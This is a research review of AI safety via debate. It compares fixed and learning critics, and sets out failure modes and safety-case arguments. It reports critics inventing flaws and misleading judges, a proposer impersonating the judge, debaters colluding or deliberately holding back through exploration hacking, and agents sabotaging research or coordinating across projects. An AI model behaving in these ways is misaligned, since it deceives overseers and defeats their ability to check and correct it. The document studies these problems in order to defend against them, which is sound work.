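An ordinary critic fixes this and raises accuracy to 75%, because the correct program averages 0.70 over both critiques and the buggy one averages 0.60. A best-of-2 critic chooses the harsher critique three times out of four, which lowers the buggy program's score to 3/4 × 0.30 + 1/4 × 0.90 = 0.45 and the correct program's to 0.675. The gap widens, but the correct program already scored higher, so accuracy stays at 75%.

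With the subtle bug instead of the obvious one, the average critique leaves the buggy program ahead, 0.75 to 0.70, and the proposer is right only 25% of the time. The best-of-2 critic puts the correct program ahead, 0.675 to 0.65, and accuracy rises to 75%. So in this calculation, a stronger critic matters only if it changes which solutions score highest.

### Adding a critic helped, but strengthening it made little difference

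Arcadia Alignment's main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the debaters and Qwen3.6-35B for the judge. Its 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F (mathematical statements to prove in Lean). The group chose questions that Sonnet solved sometimes, but no more than 60% of the time.

Selecting solutions with the judge alone had mixed effects. On the grid puzzles, going from best-of-1 to best-of-20 raised proposer accuracy by about 20 percentage points. On the programming problems, the judge accepted more of the selected solutions, but fewer were correct. Kenton and colleagues saw the same pattern in training without a critic.

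Adding a critic generally raised proposer accuracy, but replacing it with a best-of-10 critic had almost no further effect on average in any of the three domains. Similarly, an ordinary rebuttal did about as well as an optimised one. The pattern held for several debater and judge models, and for another 30 questions chosen at random from those Sonnet solved only sometimes. It also held on the programming problems when the judge could reason before voting.

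Rebuttals helped on the programming problems and grid puzzles but lowered accuracy on the Lean proofs, where they made the judge more willing to accept wrong proofs. Debate also did better than giving the proposer extra reasoning instead on the first two tasks, but did worse on Lean.

Results also varied between questions, which the averages don't show. On five of the ten programming problems, a stronger critic improved accuracy because it was better at finding inputs on which a program failed. One of these problems asked how many steps, on average, a random walk needs to visit every point of a branching network. The proposer had guessed a formula from a single example. After a weak critique that found no failing input, the judge gave the formula a 59% chance of being correct. After a stronger critique tested a network with two branches of length one, where the formula gives 6, the judge's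 estimate fell to zero.

That critique gave the true answer as 4, but it is 5. The first step reaches one end, and getting from there to the other end takes four steps on average. The critic was still right that the formula failed, and the judge didn't object to the wrong value. Selecting critiques by their effect on the judge rewards a convincing counterexample, even when part of it is false.

On another programming problem, a stronger critic lowered accuracy. Even its best critique did not include an input that broke the faulty program. Selection could then favour critiques that sounded damaging but gave the judge no good way to tell a faulty program from a correct one.

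### Many opinions or one harsh critic?

Arcadia Alignment's calculation values each solution by averaging over 50 critiques, which removes most of the luck of drawing a single one. This gives even the ordinary critic an advantage that a critic in training may not have.

In the table, averaging the critiques always ranks the correct program above the one with the obvious bug, without making any critique better. If the judge instead reads one randomly chosen critique of each program, the buggy program ranks higher whenever its critique is the weak one, which is half the time.

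A follow-up comment on Arcadia Alignment's post separated the two effects by comparing using extra samples to get a more accurate average with using them to find the harshest critique. Averaging had a large effect, while selecting the harshest critique had little effect except on the programming problems when the debate also included a rebuttal. Much of the benefit of extra critiques may therefore come from having many attempts at finding the flaw, as with several reviewers of the same paper, rather than from an opponent getting better at winning.

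This complicates the comparison with training. Kenton and colleagues normally sampled one critique for each solution Alice was learning from, so each reward depended partly on how good that critique happened to be. This noise can average out over many training steps, but it still slows learning. A fixed critic might perform much better if it wrote ten critiques of every solution instead of one, but neither study tried this in training.

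### A comparison with a checker in place of the judge

*RLAC* (Wu et al., 2025) directly compares fixed and learning critics, though not in a debate. The critic points to the part of an answer most likely to be wrong, and an outside checker decides whether that part is wrong. The critic gains nothing from a persuasive false accusation, so the comparison mostly measures how well it finds errors.

In one task, a small Qwen model wrote eight-sentence biographies, the critic named suspicious facts, and an automated system checked them against Wikipedia:

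| Critic | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Fixed | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Learning | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

The fixed critic led to a slightly higher share of correct facts, but mainly because the writer learned to state fewer facts. Late in training, about 81% of the facts the fixed critic called suspicious were correct. By then, 82.5% of all the facts were correct, so the critic did no better than random choice. About 60% of the facts the learning critic called suspicious were correct, so it still found errors about twice as often as random choice would.

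The programming results are similar. The share of the fixed critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the learning critic's share stayed above 39%. The program writer's final score was 92.1% with the fixed critic and 93.3% with the learning one, up from 91.5% before training. These scores match those on HumanEval, which has 164 problems, so the gap between the two final scores would be two problems.

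Wu and colleagues give good evidence that a fixed critic loses its ability to find errors as the proposer adapts, but much weaker evidence that this makes the proposer's final answers worse. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues make the related argument that AI agents' mistakes change as they learn, so feedback from a fixed critic becomes less useful.

### Why the two studies might disagree

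Best-of-N optimisation may be too weak to expose the problem. Best-of-20 can make a behaviour at most 20 times as common. If one solution in 10,000 contains a trick that beats both critic and judge, best-of-20 chooses such a solution at most 0.2% of the time. But training can repeatedly reinforce the trick until nearly every solution contains it, as happened when Alice learned to impersonate the judge.

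Arcadia Alignment replies that best-of-N was strong enough to fool the judge on the programming problems when there was no critic. This doesn't show that it could exploit the judge and an ordinary critic together. The group says that its proposers didn't clearly reach that point, and that a stronger critic might become useful only once they do. In the earlier example of a critic with one blind spot, a test that stopped after the first round of training would have shown no problem.

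Best-of-N also treats every question separately, so a trick that works on one question doesn't become more common on the next, as it does in training. Kenton and colleagues found signs of this when they trained on only 20% of their problems. The model did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had practised when the reward was based on the correct answers, but the gap was smaller when the reward came from the judge. They infer that ways to convince a judge carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does, perhaps because the judge makes the same errors everywhere. If so, best-of-N leaves out one of the main ways a proposer could learn to beat a fixed critic.

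The small number of questions also weakens the null result. With ten programming problems, a change of 50 percentage points in accuracy on one problem moves the average by five. Stronger selection relies on fewer of the sampled critiques, so the estimates are noisier where the effect should be largest. With rebuttals, the stronger critic appeared to help slightly at higher levels of proposer optimisation, but the uncertainty was too large to tell. In some settings, the proposer was already close to the highest accuracy it could reach, so a better critic could add little. Arcadia Alignment's result is therefore compatible with a modest benefit from training the critic.

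The critics may also have been weaker than they needed to be. To save money, the group turned off Sonnet's private reasoning, so a critic sometimes listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one. By then, the judge had reason to distrust it. A critic that reasoned first might benefit more from selection, or might already be so good that selection would add nothing.

The evidence on the other side is weak for a different reason, which is that Kenton and colleagues report their fixed-critic runs in one sentence, without accuracy figures. They say the critics were models accessed through an API (ready-made models they could use but not train), but not which models, what instructions they had or how many runs there were. These critics may have differed from the learning Bob in ability and style, as well as in whether they learned. It is also unclear whether accuracy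 rose and then fell, as the argument about exploitation predicts, or whether the critics were unhelpful from the start.

The critics' instructions could explain part of the difference. Arcadia Alignment forbade its critics to concede. The default prompt for Bob told him to confirm correct solutions, and he became consistently hostile only through training. If the fixed critics had the same prompt, they may have conceded too often, including on wrong solutions. Training would then have produced the hostility that Arcadia Alignment got with one line of instructions. This is speculation, but it would be easy to test.

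Even the main comparison by Kenton and colleagues doesn't isolate the effect of a learning critic. Their debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate of the runs without a critic, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower learning alone would delay hacking. It probably doesn't explain everything, since both players seemed to stop improving well before the end while Alice's accuracy held steady. The two players also shared weights, so practice at finding errors may have made Alice a better mathematician. If so, part of the benefit came from the critic training itself rather than from facing a better opponent.

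The theoretical argument favours a learning critic when training is long and intense, and the results of Wu and colleagues support the first step of that argument. A single sentence about preliminary runs is not enough to justify the claim that such a critic is essential. Arcadia Alignment has shown that an ordinary critic can provide most of the benefit when optimisation is light. Both findings could be true if a fixed critic works for a while and then fails.

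### An experiment that could decide

To find out, researchers could train the same proposer on the same problems with the same judge, and change only the critic:

| Critic | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| None | How much any critic helps |
| Copy of the starting model, told to confirm correct solutions | Whether an untrained critic is enough |
| Same copy, forbidden to concede | Whether instructions can supply the necessary hostility |
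| Critic from a finished debate run, now fixed | Whether training the critic once is enough |
| Critic that keeps learning | Whether it must keep adapting |

Every version should use the same learning rate, word limit and number of critiques per solution. The proposer and critic should have separate weights, so that training one doesn't directly improve the other. A second set of runs could vary the number of critiques from one to ten, to measure the benefit of averaging.

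The runs must continue well past the point where the proposer without a critic reaches its peak. If Kenton and colleagues are right, accuracy with each fixed critic will eventually fall while accuracy with the learning critic holds steady. If an ordinary critic is enough, the accuracy curves will stay close together. If the critic from a finished debate run is the only fixed critic that matches the learning critic, developers could train a critic once, check it and reuse it.

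To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference in peak accuracy at around 74%, a test would need about 7,500 separate problems for each version, or fewer if all versions answered the same ones. A collapse after the peak would be easier to detect. Each version would also need several runs, because chance differences between runs could be as large as two points.

Once the proposers are trained, the researchers could run the test that Buhl and colleagues suggest and train a new critic against each one. If the new critic quickly exposed wrong answers from the proposer trained against a fixed critic, but not from the one trained against a learning critic, the first proposer had probably learned to exploit its opponent. The researchers would need to check the new critic's objections against the correct answers, since it might instead have found a better way to mislead the judge.

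Arcadia Alignment already plans to compare its method with full training runs. Applying best-of-N to the starting model on the same problems would show whether this low-compute calculation can predict which critic will remain effective. If it predicts the first part of each accuracy curve but misses a later decline, researchers could still use it to discard poor debate rules early, but not to decide that it is safe to stop training a critic.

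## Opponents that mislead the judge, lose their skill or stop trying

A critic that keeps learning gets better at whatever wins debates, which helps only as long as exposing real errors is the best way to win. A capable critic can also win by misleading the judge. It can lose its skill at catching lies once the proposer stops telling them, or it can deliberately withhold a flaw it has found.

### Critics that learned to condemn correct answers

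Wells and colleagues (2026), in an experiment that Kenton and colleagues describe as concurrent with their own, trained both players on the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The debaters were copies of the model Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, which could write at most 768 tokens at a time. The judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B in one set of runs and Qwen itself in another. Four sources of reward for the proposer were compared:

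| Source of reward | What the judge read |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | No judge |
| Judge alone | Solution |
| Short debate | Solution, critique |
| Long debate | Solution, critique, rebuttal, critic's final reply |

Proposer accuracy rose in every run. With Llama as the judge, both kinds of debate did better than the judge alone but worse than training on the correct answers. With Qwen as the judge, the results were too close to separate, probably because Qwen already distinguished correct solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly.

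Meanwhile, in the long debates with Llama, judge accuracy dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mostly because Llama rejected more and more correct solutions. Qwen's verdicts worsened in the same way, but more slowly and less severely.

The transcripts showed that this happened because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, insisting that it was incomplete or not a proper proof. In the long debates, it first agreed that the solution seemed correct, so the proposer had nothing to rebut. It then declared the solution wrong in its final reply, when the proposer could no longer answer.

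Proposer accuracy could still rise because training the proposer requires only that the judge accept correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Wells and colleagues ran eight debates on each problem and compared the proposer's reward in each debate with the average of the eight. If six of the eight solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, judge accuracy is only 39%. But rewards for correct solutions average 0.04 above the overall mean and rewards for wrong ones 0.11 below it, so training still favours correct solutions.

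Harsh critiques do slow learning. In this example, the judge rejects all eight solutions about 24% of the time, and the proposer then learns nothing from the problem. If an even harsher critic reduced the acceptance rates to 2% for correct solutions and 0.5% for incorrect ones, a correct solution would still be four times as likely to be accepted, but the proposer would learn nothing from 88% of problems. This may be why Alice's accuracy collapsed when Kenton and colleagues put no word limit on Bob and he won almost every debate. The accuracy of the proposer trained by Wells and colleagues might also have collapsed in a longer run.

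The evidence that debate improved the proposer is weak. Wells and colleagues reported results from one random seed, put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the judge alone, and did not test a fixed critic. Kenton and colleagues add that the starting model had nearly mastered this set of problems, which left little room for improvement. The critic's behaviour is better established, because it appeared with both judges and is easy to see in the transcripts.

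### Invented flaws and persuasive style

Kenton and colleagues found similar behaviour even with a word limit. With their weakened judge, Bob made up quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the problem. His valid critiques were mostly about copying errors. With the normal judge, he pointed out real gaps in her reasoning but also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

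A debater's style can also sway people. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, generated debates about four detective stories and asked 369 people to read one debate each and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless length, professional-sounding jargon or logical fallacies. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not it was defending the truth. No single style had a statistically significant effect.

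The design probably made debate look more vulnerable than it is. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the manipulation. But a debater trained on thousands of verdicts might find much more effective tricks.

### The advantage of speaking last

Wells and colleagues blame their critic's behaviour on two features of the rules. The rules rewarded the critic only when the judge rejected the solution, not for honesty, and always gave it the last word. Kenton and colleagues had noted in 2024 that when debaters take turns, the second can rebut the first one's final argument without being rebutted in return.

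AI judges seem to favour later speakers. In *Debatrix* (2024), a paper on AI judges of competitive debates, GPT-4 always chose one of the later teams, usually the team that spoke last. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect more directly. Four models debated 145 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. When the debaters took turns, the second had a significant advantage. The questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment could not measure whether this made verdicts less accurate.

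The study by Liu and colleagues can't show whether people do the same. The side defending the truth always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so any effect of speaking order couldn't be separated from differences between the stories.

There are several ways to reduce an advantage of this kind:

- **Simultaneous statements.** Wells and colleagues suggest having both sides write their final statements at the same time. The critic could then no longer tailor its last attack to the proposer's last defence, but it could still agree at first and attack at the end. A ban on new objections in the final turn would deal with this more directly. Liu and colleagues had a similar rule against new evidence in rebuttals.
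- **Both orders.** Irving and colleagues suggest holding two debates with the order reversed and having the judge decide who did better overall. This doubles the judge's reading, and it doesn't work for a proposer and critic, because the critic needs a solution to criticise.
- **A handicap.** Go gives the second player extra points to make up for moving second, and Irving and colleagues suggest doing something similar in debate.

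Irving and colleagues warn that simultaneous statements may make the game noisier or harder to learn, because each side has to guess what the other will say. In 2023, Anthropic trained debaters that each wrote a single argument for an assigned answer without seeing the opponent's argument, and the debaters still became more persuasive.

Reversing the order also doesn't make a biased judge better at telling which side is right. Suppose a judge picks the right side 85% of the time when that side speaks last and 45% when it speaks first. Using both orders equally removes the advantage of speaking last, but the judge is still right only 65% of the time. Kenton and colleagues found a similar limit in 2024 with AI judges that favoured an answer because of its position in the prompt. Showing the judges both orders made the results less variable but left the average bias unchanged.

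A handicap helps only if it changes who wins. If the proposer received a fixed bonus in every debate, correct and wrong solutions would gain equally, and its incentives would stay the same. But suppose the judge votes eight times, and the critic's last word leaves a correct solution with a 40% chance of winning each vote and a wrong one with a 10% chance. The handicap can then lower the number of votes the proposer needs:

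| Proposer's reward | Correct solution | Wrong solution | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the votes | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Wins with at least 5 votes | 17% | under 0.1% | 17 points |
| Wins with at least 3 votes | 68% | 4% | 65 points |

Developers would need to know how large the bias is to choose the right threshold, and the bias could grow as the critic learns.

### Making false accusations costly

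Wells and colleagues also suggest penalizing the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that an objection is false. Suppose a critic gains one point if the judge believes its objection, loses c points if the judge decides the objection is false, and scores zero if it concedes. If the judge believes 90% of real objections and 60% of invented ones, then with any penalty between 1.5 and 9 points, the critic gains on average by raising real objections but loses on average by inventing them. If emotional language gets the judge to believe 90% of invented objections too, no penalty can discourage them without also discouraging real ones.

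Penalties work only if the judge can already recognise some false accusations. Wells and colleagues had not yet tested their penalties, and they worry that each fix might just lead to a subtler trick. Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in preliminary runs, but this did no better than training without a critic.

A more direct approach is to improve the judge. Anthropic trained a judge to predict the correct answers to questions about hidden stories while the debaters learned to persuade it. Its accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge, trained on the same questions without the debates, stayed at about 67%, so the improvement came from learning to judge arguments. The trained judge was also less affected by differences in strength between the debaters, though a stronger liar still misled it often. This training needs questions with known answers, and a judge trained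 on stories might not become better at judging research proposals.

The structure of the debate might also help. In the comments on a 2025 post by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, one reader predicted that two superhuman debaters would compete to manipulate the judge instead of explaining difficult truths. One of the post's authors was unsure, but thought honesty had a better chance if the debate narrowed to a single claim, because a debater could then lose over one inconsistency or manipulative argument instead of burying it among many claims. Neither Wells and colleagues nor Kenton and colleagues tested this, because their debates were always about the whole solution.

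### Honest debaters may forget how to catch lies

Even a critic that never misleads the judge can become less useful as training succeeds. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle:

1. Both debaters learn to be honest and to point out flaws.
2. With no more lies to expose, they forget how to expose them.
3. One debater starts lying again and wins for a while.

The other debater may then relearn how to catch lies, and the cycle can start again. A debater can forget a skill even though the game doesn't reward forgetting, because training keeps changing the model and doesn't reinforce skills that never affect the reward.

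Irving and colleagues argue that a system could be safe either because its debaters stay honest throughout training or because debate quickly corrects any debater that suddenly starts lying. They see a wider dilemma in this, because long periods of honesty may weaken the ability to correct lies. A system that relies on honesty alone could then fail badly after a large disturbance.

Kenton and colleagues saw no clear sign of cycling, but their test could have missed a slow decline because it only matched players from neighbouring stages of training. Even at her best, Alice got about a quarter of the problems wrong, so Bob always had errors to practise on. An opponent is more likely to lose its skill when the proposer is almost always right. Practising on honest mistakes may also prepare an opponent poorly for catching deliberate deception.

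One safeguard is to save earlier versions of the debaters and keep using them as opponents. Wells and colleagues ran 512 debates in each training step. If the proposer lied in 1% of them, the critic would see about five lies per step. If a quarter of the debates instead used an early proposer that lied in 40% of its debates, the critic would see about 55.

Game-playing systems show that such a pool can help but isn't always needed. The first version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, trained against a pool of past opponents, while later versions did not. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, also trained against past versions of itself.

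In 2026, one researcher compared three ways of training neural networks to play tic-tac-toe:

| Opponent in training | Result |
|---|---|
| Current opponent only | Unstable, with the weakest play |
| Four versions chosen at random, aiming for the best average score | Mostly smooth, with sudden large swings |
| The hardest of four versions chosen at random | Most stable, with the strongest play |

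A pool of past opponents may help less in debate than in tic-tac-toe, where the rules decide who wins, so the hardest opponent is the best player. In debate, the hardest past critic might be the one best at fooling the judge, and training against it could teach the proposer to defend against tricks rather than to avoid errors. A pool for debate would need some way to select critics that win by finding real flaws, such as testing them on questions with known answers. Storing many copies of a large language model is also expensive.

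### Debaters that hold back

A debater might also hold back because it has a goal outside the debate. Suppose both debaters want a false research result to go unnoticed. The proposer includes it, the critic says nothing, and it looks to the judge as if a skilled critic found no flaw.

The zero-sum reward is meant to keep a critic from staying silent about a flaw, because the critic earns more by exposing it. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but concluded that this would make collusion easier. Nobody can define honesty precisely enough to measure it, so the two debaters could collect the reward by telling lies that agreed with each other. They also note that a debater able to hack the software running the debate could change the rules so that both sides always win.

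Training can only reinforce behaviour that occurs. If a silent critic exposes the flaw by chance once in 1,000 debates, a training step with 512 debates has a 40% chance of including an exposure. Training will reward that exposure, and the critic should soon stop staying silent. If the critic does so only once in a billion debates, 100 such steps have about a 0.005% chance of including an exposure. The critic's reward would then level off, just as it would if there were no flaws left to find.

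This is called exploration hacking. One reader of UK AISI's post compared the debaters to prisoners whose captors make them compete against each other. The prisoners may gain more by escaping together, no matter how the captors design the game.

### A safety argument with four claims

Buhl and colleagues, some of them from the same institute, worked out what developers would have to show before trusting a system trained by debate. They sketched a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take people one or two weeks, and submits a paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

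The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game almost as well as possible.
2. When both sides play this well, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Its error rate stays low while the company is using it.
4. Errors at this rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The first claim fails if a debater is holding back. Steady rewards and reasonable-looking outputs would suggest that training had converged, but the debaters might still not be using the best strategy. Buhl and colleagues therefore require an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the debaters are not missing large rewards from strategies they haven't tried.

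They admit nobody knows how to get such a guarantee, but suggest several places to start. One is to draw many samples from a trusted model and see how much better its best attempts are, which would give a minimum for what a trained debater should have discovered. Another is to train a model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. Researchers could also look for signs of untried strategies in the system's internals, or deliberately build models that hold back and see which methods expose them.

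This approach would spare developers from having to define or detect scheming. They would only need to show that no available strategy was much better than the system's own, whatever its motives. One of the post's authors applied the same reasoning to collusion. A critic that ignores a flaw would have earned more by pointing it out, so evidence that further exploration would gain little is also evidence against collusion.

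Another reader replied that providing this guarantee would require solving most of the alignment problem. Suppose an AI system knows a password that people could check but never guess. Random exploration won't find the password, so a complete guarantee would have to ensure that the system reveals anything it knows that people can verify. The reader considered this nearly as hard as aligning the system. The reader also expected further training to keep making debaters stronger, so developers might never be able to tell when the debaters were good enough.

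The judge could also join the collusion. The author acknowledged that the sketch barely covers this, but hoped that a judge with only narrow, human-level ability would be unable to hold back strategically. But a weaker judge is easier to fool, so this protection against collusion could make misleading arguments more effective.

### Why training must continue during use

An agent that plays well during training may not do so afterwards. It will face new kinds of questions, and it might have behaved well only because it was in training. Buhl and colleagues therefore want debates to assess every answer and action while the system is in use, and developers to keep retraining it on the results. They would also train a separate version of the model to check each finished paper, and use the paper only if it passed several debates in a row.

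This works only if developers can correct a problem before it does too much damage. The most harm one decision can do, ρ, multiplied by the delay before retraining, k, must be small compared with everything at stake. With a perfect reward, the total loss over T decisions is at most proportional to ρk√T. Making 100 times as many decisions raises this limit only tenfold, so the limit on the average loss per decision falls.

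If the reward still misses a share ε of errors, the limit gains a term proportional to ρεT. This term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so the judge's blind spots cause as much harm per decision late in training as at the start, and continued training can't make these errors negligible.

A low average error rate also doesn't rule out a coordinated attack. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions per project with an error rate of 0.1%, and sabotage requires ten bad actions. If errors are independent, a project has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing at least ten. But an agent that took no bad actions in 49 projects and 100 in the fiftieth would have the same average. To rule this out, developers need a limit on errors within each project and evidence that the agent can't coordinate between projects. Buhl and colleagues list coordination between copies of the same system as one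 way their argument could fail, even with regular resets.

They don't think the overall argument is strong with current techniques. It covers only systems that are not extremely superhuman, in uses where serious harm would take many bad actions. If a system could cause a disaster with one action, retraining would come too late.

### Starting before the debaters want to collude

In Google DeepMind's post on debate training, Kenton and colleagues accept that two already misaligned systems could easily collude to fool a judge. They propose starting debate training earlier, before systems are misaligned enough to do so. If a critic then began to hold back slightly, it would earn less reward than versions that kept attacking, and training would correct the change while it was still small. Developers could also run full debates occasionally after training to catch bad behaviour, since the debaters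 would already be used to competing.

Timing matters because training can reward a critic that still sometimes exposes flaws, while one that almost never does can escape correction. But language models go through other kinds of training before debate training starts, and Kenton and colleagues warn that rewarding an agent for cheating on tests could lead to wider misalignment. Developers would need evidence that the starting model was not already inclined to collude.

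They would also have to keep the game competitive as the systems became more capable. If a critic loses its skill for lack of practice, or the judge stops responding to real errors, an honest attack may no longer get more reward than staying silent. Training then could not correct a critic that began to hold back.

There is little direct evidence on whether an early start works. In the closest test, Kenton and colleagues told debaters to mislead. They did not test models that had learned to misbehave, and left that for future work.
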